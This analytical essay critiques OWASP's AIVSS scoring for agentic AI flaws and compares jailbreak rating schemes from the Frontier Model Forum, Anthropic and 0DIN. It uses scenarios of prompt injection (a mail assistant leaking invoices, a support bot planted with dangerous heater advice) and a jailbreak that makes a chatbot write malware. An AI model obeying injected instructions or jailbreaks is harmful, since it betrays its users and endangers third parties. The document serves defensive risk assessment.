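| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human is always involved | Acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical work | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Reads and writes within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools, such as cloud or database access |
| Language | Structured input only | Natural language for questions and retrieval | Natural language directly drives tools and planning |
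| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as the user's location | Broad signals drive autonomous decisions |
| Non-determinism | Follows fixed rules | Limited variation with strict guardrails | High variation with weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions |
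| Identity | One fixed account | Limited changes, for example for one tool | Takes on new roles while running |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Works in a complex network of agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own instructions or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

### The formula

The factors all have equal weight. In version 0.8, the calculation has two steps:

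- Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

OWASP calls the uplift the Agentic AI Risk Score, or AARS. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 (the default) if a working demonstration or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP weights a demonstration almost as heavily as a real attack because a prompt injection is often plain language that anyone can reuse.

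The mitigation factor is 1 if defences are absent or weak, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong, tested and consistently enforced. The default is 1. The assessor rounds the result to the nearest tenth and uses the same severity ratings as CVSS.

AIVSS requires a CVSS 4.0 score. Both official scores for EchoLeak use version 3.1, so a customer who wanted an AIVSS score for it would first have to write a version 4.0 vector.

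### Scoring Maria's assistant

Maria's mail assistant can search her whole mailbox and send messages without asking her. The theft of her invoices has the CVSS 4.0 vector `AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:P/VC:H/VI:N/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N`, which scores 7.1.

Suppose the assistant remembers things only within a session, keeps partial logs and always uses Maria's account. Autonomy, Language and Non-determinism then score 1. Tools, Context, Opacity and Persistence score 0.5, and the other three factors score 0. Some of these ratings are debatable, including the one for Tools. A tool that can write to anyone is not tightly limited, but a mailbox is much less powerful than OWASP's examples of a full rating for Tools.

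The factors add up to 5.0. With the default multipliers, the uplift is 2.9 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.41, and the AIVSS score is 7.1 + 1.41 = 8.51, which rounds to 8.5.

The next table shows versions of the assistant with different levels of autonomy and access. The chatbot has no tools, takes no actions and uses language only to answer questions. The last agent can run commands on Maria's laptop, so Tools and Self-modification both rise to 1.

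| Product | CVSS 4.0 | Sum of factors | Uplift | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 5.3 | 3.0 | 1.37 | 6.7 |
| Mail assistant that can search only meeting notices | 5.3 | 5.0 | 2.28 | 7.6 |
| Mail assistant that needs Maria's approval to send | 6.9 | 4.0 | 1.20 | 8.1 |
| Mail assistant as described above | 7.1 | 5.0 | 1.41 | 8.5 |
| Agent with command access | 8.7 | 6.5 | 0.82 | 9.5 |

The order is sensible, but the uplift is odd for a measure of amplification. The agent with command access has the highest sum of factors and the smallest uplift, while the chatbot, which can only answer, gets a larger one. This is because the uplift is a share of the distance between the CVSS score and 10. Raising one factor from 0 to 1 adds 0.77 points to a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1, but only 0.07 points to a flaw that scores 9.3.

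The AIVSS score also falls only slightly when a team makes the repairs that OWASP recommends. Limiting the assistant to meeting notices lowers the CVSS score from 7.1 to 5.3, which changes the rating from High to Medium, but it lowers the AIVSS score only from 8.5 to 7.6, which is still High. OWASP advises treating all scores within one rating as equivalent, so a team that followed this advice would conclude that the restriction had made no difference.

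AIVSS ratings are also high in OWASP's own examples, which cover one scenario for each of ten kinds of risk. Under CVSS, three scenarios are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. Under AIVSS, seven are Critical and three are High, so a team has less basis for deciding what to repair first.

### OWASP's own prompt injection example

In the scenario with the lowest CVSS score, an attacker uses a series of prompts to gradually shift an online assistant's goal until the assistant gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1 and the factors add up to 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, so the AIVSS score is 7.1. OWASP presents this as a case where most of the risk comes from the agent rather than the underlying flaw.

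Much of that contrast comes from a mistake in the CVSS vector. OWASP sets User Interaction to Active because "the attacker must engage in a dialogue." FIRST's metric covers only people other than the attacker, so by OWASP's reasoning the value should be None. The CVSS score would then be 6.3 and the AIVSS score 8.6, so the vulnerability would account for most of the final score and the agent for 2.3 points.

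OWASP also seems to rate Self-modification too high. It gives this factor a 1 because the assistant updates its own goal, but its table of ratings reserves 1 for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code, so 0.5 seems closer. With the original CVSS score, that change alone would lower the result from 7.1 to 6.7 and the severity from High to Medium.

### Whether agent factors can lower a severe score

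In version 0.5 they could, and usually did. OWASP simply added up the ten factors, averaged the total with the CVSS score, and multiplied by the threat multiplier:

- AIVSS 0.5 = (CVSS + sum of factors) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier

Any flaw whose CVSS score was higher than the agent's total therefore lost points. Eight of the ten examples in version 0.5 ended below their CVSS score. The largest drop was for a compromised software library that gave an attacker complete control of the machine running the agent. Its CVSS score was 9.3, but the factors added up to only 1.0, so its AIVSS score was 5.0.

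OWASP defended this result by arguing that the agent's abilities did little to amplify the flaw, so the low total "correctly moderates the very high CVSS score." But the flaw is just as severe without that amplification, because an attacker who controls the whole machine is equally dangerous however simple the agent is.

Version 0.8 replaced the average with the uplift, which can never be negative, and the compromised library now scores 9.7. OWASP made several other changes:

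- It dropped the factor for goal-driven planning and added the one for language.
- It lowered the threat multiplier for flaws with no known exploit from a suggested 0.91 to 0.5, though the multiplier now affects only the uplift.
- It added the mitigation factor.

The mitigation factor in version 0.8 can still lower a severe score. No score can exceed 10 before mitigation, so a flaw with strong mitigation can score at most 6.7, which is below High, and one with partial mitigation at most 8.3, which is below Critical. With strong mitigation, the compromised library would score 6.5, although OWASP describes the CVSS score as a "baseline risk floor".

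Lowering a score for good defences is reasonable, and CVSS allows it through the Environmental metrics, but the analyst has to specify which metric value a defence changes. In AIVSS, a single judgement that mitigation is "strong" lowers the whole score by a third, including the part that comes from CVSS.

### Counting the same fact twice

Letting Maria's agent run commands raises its CVSS impact and its ratings for Tools and Self-modification, so the assessor has recorded one permission in three places. OWASP's example of tool misuse has a similar overlap. It rates the impact on the agent High because the agent can execute code, and gives Tools a 1 for the same reason. It rates the impact on other systems High because the agent is connected to internal development tools, and gives Multi-agent a 1 because the agent is connected to other agents in the development process.

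An assessor can also count Maria's approval three times. It makes User Interaction Active in the CVSS vector and lowers Autonomy to 0, which together give the score of 8.1 in the table. If the assessor also treats it as a partial mitigation, the score falls to 6.7, below the CVSS score of 6.9.

The factors also overlap. A full rating for Language requires natural language to drive tools, so it partly repeats the Tools rating. A full rating for Context requires the agent to make autonomous decisions, so it partly repeats the Autonomy rating. An assistant that gains the power to act can score higher on all four factors.

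The Non-determinism factor in AIVSS raises the score of an unpredictable system, whereas CVSS can lower it. Suppose one mail assistant obeys the caterer every time and another obeys him one time in twenty. If their CVSS vectors and other factors are the same, the first could get 0 for Non-determinism and score 8.2, while the second gets 1 and scores 8.5, even though the first is easier to attack. If the analyst also sets Attack Requirements to Present for the second assistant, its unreliability lowers the CVSS score and raises the AIVSS uplift.

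One defense of the factor is that an unpredictable agent is harder to test and protect. OWASP also says assessors should think about an agent's flaws in terms of probability, but AIVSS, like CVSS, doesn't include a success rate.

### A score for a flaw or for a deployment

OWASP calls the uplift specific to each vulnerability, but its factor definitions mostly describe the agent. An assessor who takes the definitions literally will give every flaw in Maria's assistant the same sum of factors, including flaws unrelated to its autonomy or memory.

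If an analyst gives the harmless "pineapple" email a CVSS score of 0, its AIVSS rating is still Medium. The distance to 10 is 10, so the uplift is 10 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 4.85, which rounds to an AIVSS score of 4.9. A sensible assessor would probably not score such a flaw at all, but the formula allows it, and OWASP's reporting format accepts a CVSS score of 0.

OWASP's examples mostly rate a factor by its relevance to the attack instead. In one scenario, a programming mistake leaves gaps in an agent's logs, and Language gets 0 because the mistake has nothing to do with natural language. This approach makes more sense, but it leaves much more to the assessor's judgement and produces some strange ratings. In another scenario, an attacker uses a deepfake to extort money from a chief executive. OWASP rates the attacker's own agent and gives it 1 for Non-determinism, partly because nobody can predict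 how the victim will respond.

On either reading, an AIVSS score describes a flaw in one particular deployment. A vendor can't publish a single score for all its customers if some require approval for outgoing mail and others don't. OWASP seems to accept this, since it recommends a new assessment whenever someone adds a tool, a model or another agent. AIVSS therefore works better for a company assessing its own agent than for a public record like a CVE entry.

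### Where the weights come from

The designers set the weights by judgement. In version 0.5, OWASP gave the CVSS score and the agent's total equal weight because it considered the flaw and its setting equally important. It limited each factor to three ratings to make assessments easier to repeat, and said it preferred simple arithmetic to weights nobody could explain. That preference is reasonable for a first draft, but it doesn't show that memory matters as much as autonomy.

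Version 0.8 has a table of the factors that matter most for each kind of risk. For the manipulation of an agent's goals, these are Language, Autonomy, Non-determinism and Context. The formula does not use the table and weights all ten factors equally. OWASP says its designers agreed on the lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, as a provisional value, and it expects to revise this value when organisations report how well their defences work.

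OWASP also warns against averaging AIVSS scores and says that the step from 5 to 6 on its scale doesn't represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. The warning is correct, but it also applies to the AIVSS formula, which subtracts a CVSS score from 10 and takes a percentage of the difference.

CVSS also relies on expert opinion, but Mell and colleagues checked its version 3.1 scores against a separate ranking by experts. OWASP's description of the AIVSS scoring method reports no independent trial and no study of whether different assessors reach the same score.

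The closest thing to such a study is a comparison of OWASP's two versions, which rate nearly the same scenarios. For the assistant whose goal an attacker gradually shifts, both versions give the same CVSS vector but rate four of their nine shared factors differently, and three of those went from 0 to 1. For the compromised library, the sum of factors rose from 1.0 to 6.5. Changes in the definitions may explain some of this, but version 0.5 also gives the library's total as 1.0 in one place and 2.0 in another. If the people who designed the factors can differ this much, other assessors probably will too.

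OWASP offers one piece of evidence, a December 2025 survey that ranked the ten kinds of risk by severity. It calls the survey "an external validation signal", but the respondents were contributors to the project. They placed manipulation of an agent's goals among the three most severe risks, while the AIVSS example for that risk has the lowest score of the ten. The averages for the ten risks covered at most 31% of the possible range. OWASP takes this narrow spread as support for a system with many factors, but it could equally mean that the respondents disagreed or saw little difference between the risks.

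There is little sign of adoption outside the project. OWASP refers to organisations that have used AIVSS through several rounds of assessment, but doesn't name any. Contributors include people from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which shows interest but not necessarily use. A separate OWASP list of the ten main risks for agents draws on the AIVSS risk categories, and OWASP rightly says this is not independent validation. The project is working on a decision tree based on SSVC to turn its scores into actions.

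### FIRST's extensions framework

FIRST's extensions framework, introduced with CVSS version 3.1, is another way to add what CVSS leaves out. It lets an industry define extra metrics, such as for privacy or safety, without changing the official metrics or score. The Supplemental metrics in version 4.0 also add information without changing the score.

AIVSS uses the CVSS score as an input and reports a new score with the same scale and rating names. OWASP warns that the two scores are not directly comparable, but a manager who sees 8.5 and "High" on a dashboard may not know which one it is. For Maria's mail assistant, a CVSS extension based on OWASP's factors would instead leave the official score at 7.1 and list the agent's properties after it. A reader could then dispute the assistant's autonomy rating without recalculating the severity of the flaw.

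Version 0.5 was closer to this approach, because OWASP printed the two parts of each score side by side, as in `(CVSS:9.3/AARS:1.0)`. Readers could see that the library had a severe flaw despite its overall score of only 5.0. Version 0.8 makes the single number the main result and the parts optional, although its format for machine-readable reports still requires the CVSS vector and all ten ratings.

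An extension gives a team a list of properties, which is harder to sort flaws by than a single number. But the single number is worth having only if it ranks the flaws better than CVSS does, and OWASP hasn't yet shown that it does. An extension could also record facts that AIVSS has no factor for, such as an attack's measured success rate and the date of the test.

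## Rating jailbreaks and harmful output

AIVSS starts from a CVSS score, which requires some loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The theft of Maria's invoices clearly involves such a loss, but many jailbreaks don't, even when the model's output is far more dangerous than the stolen invoices.

### Why a jailbreak can score zero

Suppose Daniel wants to break into companies' networks. He has an ordinary account with a chatbot whose developer trained it to refuse to write malicious software. He words his request so that the chatbot doesn't refuse, and it writes the program. Unlike the caterer, who turned Maria's assistant against her, Daniel is using his own account, and his victims may never have heard of the chatbot.

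An analyst would rate Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability all as None. Daniel hasn't read anyone's data, he hasn't altered any stored data or anyone else's answers, and the service still runs. The score is therefore 0 in both versions of CVSS, however easy the attack was.

Counting the victims' computers as subsequent systems is hard to justify, because Daniel's program still has to get into them, and any flaw that lets it in should have its own score. Daniel also hasn't used the program yet, so the analyst can't be confident that it will do any harm.

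A better argument is that a refusal can work as access control. Anthropic blocks its model Claude Fable 5 from some legitimate security work, such as developing exploits, until it can limit access to "known good actors". If a developer reserved such help for vetted customers and Daniel got it with an ordinary account, he would have exceeded his privileges. But CVSS measures confidentiality by the information a system loses, and a program written on request was not secret to begin with. Even an analyst who accepted the argument could only choose between Low and High, and neither rating measures how much more Daniel can now do.

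The same wording can still be a security problem in another product. If Daniel's chatbot could search other customers' records and his wording made it show them to him, CVSS would apply as usual. Microsoft also judges jailbreaks by their consequences, according to Kumari in *Explained*.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that when nobody can fully solve a security problem, organisations need a standard way to describe its severity so they can decide what to deal with first. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by the AI industry, has proposed such a standard for jailbreaks, and the press reported the proposal in November 2026. The Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

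The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has four components, each scored from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the two ends of each scale.

| Component | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools already offer | About what the model could do with no safeguards |
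| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesigning the jailbreak |
| Ease of deployment | Someone with a high degree of knowledge has to steer the model | A novice can get an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

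Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the other two components measure likelihood. The severity and likelihood scores add up to a final rating from Low to Critical, but capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for that rating.

Such limits are needed because a plain sum can rank a useless jailbreak above a powerful one. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond what free tools do would still get 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 points out of 12 if anyone could look it up, a novice could use it and it worked for every kind of attack. A jailbreak that unlocks the model's full ability at one task, but only for an expert with a large budget, would get 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 3. The ceiling excludes the useless jailbreak, and the floor presumably keeps the powerful one from landing at the bottom of the scale.

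Version 1.0 is a draft. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

The new framework closely resembles a draft scale that Anthropic published in July 2026, after an incident that made Fable 5 temporarily unavailable. Tom's Hardware notes the similarity but has no confirmation that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, helped write the framework. Anthropic's scale also has four components, and scoring stops if the capability gain is zero. Its final levels run from 0 to 4, and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one before. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for example if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak, but they may not lower it.

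Anthropic also separates skill at attacking computers from skill with language models. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows how to attack computers, while ease of weaponization depends partly on how skilled the user must be with language models. If a jailbreak produces ten programs and only an expert can tell which one works, the capability gain is lower because the attacker still needs the expertise to identify it.

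### The same jailbreak two years later

Suppose Daniel's wording works for one kind of malicious program and a few targets, and the result is clearly better than anything he could buy. He needed some privileged access to find the wording, but a novice could use it. Two years later, someone has posted it online, and free tools write equally good programs. The intermediate scores below are a matter of judgement.

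| Component | When Daniel finds it | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 1 | 3 |
| Plain sum | 7 | 7 |

The sum hasn't changed, but the jailbreak no longer gives an attacker anything new, so the ceiling applies. The Forum stresses that a score of zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, and leaves such cases to the platform's own policies and standard cybersecurity ratings. Daniel's jailbreak also gets a 0 on the standard rating, so in practice only the platform's policies can address it.

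Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a real flaw in a widely used software library. A jailbreak that made a model discover Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak today gets zero because every scanner detects the flaw. Log4Shell's own CVSS Base score, by contrast, does not fall when scanners become able to detect the flaw.

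A moving baseline makes sense if the purpose is to measure what an attacker gains. It also means that a rating needs a date, and that someone has to decide what counts as already available. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, testers ran the same attacks on four leading models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest and none in the two strongest. If the weak models count as already available, and Daniel could get equally good help from one of them, a new jailbreak of a strong model might provide no capability gain. The jailbreak's rating would then fall because a competitor's model was poorly protected.

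A jailbreak's rating could depend heavily on whether the baseline includes competitors' models only as sold, or also after someone has jailbroken them. If jailbroken models count, two developers with the same problem could each cite the other's model as the baseline, and both jailbreaks would be rated zero. Tom's Hardware describes the baseline as what existing models or tools can do "right off the bat", which suggests that a model that has to be jailbroken first shouldn't count. But it also mentions that attackers could use models with fewer safeguards instead, so a poorly protected competitor would still lower the rating.

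The same jailbreak can also fit both ends of the capability gain scale. One that removes every safeguard from an outdated model fits the description of a 3, because the model performs as if it had no safeguards, but it also fits the description of a 0 if newer tools do the same work. A score of 0 seems better, given the framework's purpose.

Another scheme leaves the baseline out. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that pays researchers for reporting flaws in AI models, calculates a score out of 10:

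- Score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects it works for + 0.3 × fidelity of the output)

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works for 2 of 3 subjects and has an average fidelity of 80%. The score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 6.95. A jailbreak that worked perfectly everywhere would score 10 even if its output were available in any public library. Affecting more vendors always raises this score but could lower the capability gain under the Forum's framework. 0DIN's score is more useful for measuring how widely a technique works, while the Forum's framework is more useful for deciding whether the technique matters.

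### Rating output by deployment

The Forum's framework doesn't cover a chatbot that insults customers or gives them bad medical advice. In *Beyond CVSS*, Barlow (2026) proposes keeping security findings in CVSS and having each company rate harmful output on its own table, according to the kind of harm, the audience and the worst possible consequence for the company. Barlow writes for Intigriti, which has a commercial interest in the idea because it runs programmes that reward researchers for reporting flaws and designs such tables with its customers.

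Her example of a security finding is an injection that makes a shop's chatbot return another customer's order. This breaches confidentiality, so CVSS works. Her example of harmful output is a model that produces hateful language on demand. Nobody has stolen or altered anything, and the damage depends on where the words appear. They could be a disaster for the publisher in marketing for a children's book, but might be an embarrassment on an internal page. Microsoft similarly assesses content issues separately from security flaws.

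Barlow is right that a single score for "hateful language" would be meaningless. CVSS's Environmental metrics don't help much, since they adjust for technical harm and not for harm to a company's reputation. But a table based on the company's losses can leave out harm to everyone else. If Daniel uses a bookshop's chatbot to write his malicious program, his victims may lose a great deal even if the bookshop loses nothing. The Forum's framework suits that case better because it rates what the attacker can do, whoever owns the chatbot. Two companies' findings also can't be compared when each company uses its own table, which is acceptable for deciding how much to pay a researcher but less so for informing the public.

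The two kinds of finding can also be hard to separate. Barlow lists "unsafe tool use" among the safety findings, but an agent that wrongly deletes a mailbox causes a loss of integrity. If an attacker made it do so, the finding should be scored with CVSS.

### A support bot that gives dangerous advice

Suppose a gas heater company's support bot answers questions using posts from a public forum. An attacker hides an instruction in a new post. The bot then tells a customer that it is safe to keep using a heater whose warning light is on, and she believes it and is hurt.

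This is a security finding because an outsider has changed what the bot tells other people. If the analyst counts the misleading answer as a Low impact on Integrity, as with the caterer's summary, the version 4.0 Base score is 5.3. The answer is also harmful output, and 5.3 doesn't reflect the danger, since recommending the wrong colour of heater would get the same score. The finding therefore needs both a CVSS score for how the attacker got in and a rating from the company's table for what a wrong answer about a warning light could do.

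If the customer had instead jailbroken the bot herself to get the same answer, the Base score would be 0. If the model had made a mistake, there would be no attack to score. The advice is equally dangerous in all three cases, but only a rating based on the outcome would be the same for all of them.

### Human safety in CVSS

CVSS 4.0 can record injuries through its safety metrics. SecurityWeek quotes FIRST as saying that these metrics extend the standard's use to industrial control systems and connected devices, where a software flaw can make a machine hurt someone.

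The vendor can use the Supplemental metric Safety, which CERT/CC's *Safety* reproduces. Its value is Negligible or Present, depending on how the consequences rank in IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems. Present covers the categories "marginal", "critical" and "catastrophic". Supplemental metrics don't change the score, so the heater company's bot stays at 5.3.

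The customer can raise the score further through the Environmental metrics, where the modified impact on a subsequent system's integrity or availability can be set to Safety, which ranks above High. According to CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4*, this value applies when exploiting the flaw can lead to a person being "predictably injured". If the heater company bought its bot from another firm, it is the customer and can set this value. Changing only Modified Subsequent System Integrity to Safety raises the score from 5.3 to 7.9 and the severity from Medium to High.

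The score is also 7.9 if the analyst rates every Base impact None, reasoning that a wrong answer doesn't modify any data. The Base score is then 0, so the whole result comes from one judgement about injury.

Whether that judgement is justified depends on what "predictably" means. A hacked machine can injure a bystander who does nothing, whereas the heater's owner has to read the advice, believe it and act on it. The specification, quoted in Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, discusses safety impact for systems whose intended use or fitness of purpose is "aligned to safety". A bot whose job includes explaining a gas heater's warning lights seems to qualify, because customers use it to find out whether they are in danger. A clothing shop's bot that an attacker tricks into giving medical advice probably doesn't, although a customer who followed the advice could be hurt just as badly.

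Barlow is therefore right to distinguish the CVSS safety metric, which concerns injury from exploiting a technical flaw, from AI safety in her broader sense. The heater bot falls under both. CVSS has no safety value for the hateful chatbot, because it injures nobody in the metric's sense. CERT/CC's *Safety Impact* also counts financial losses and damage to property and the environment, so it would cover a heater ruined by bad advice, but not an insult in a children's book.
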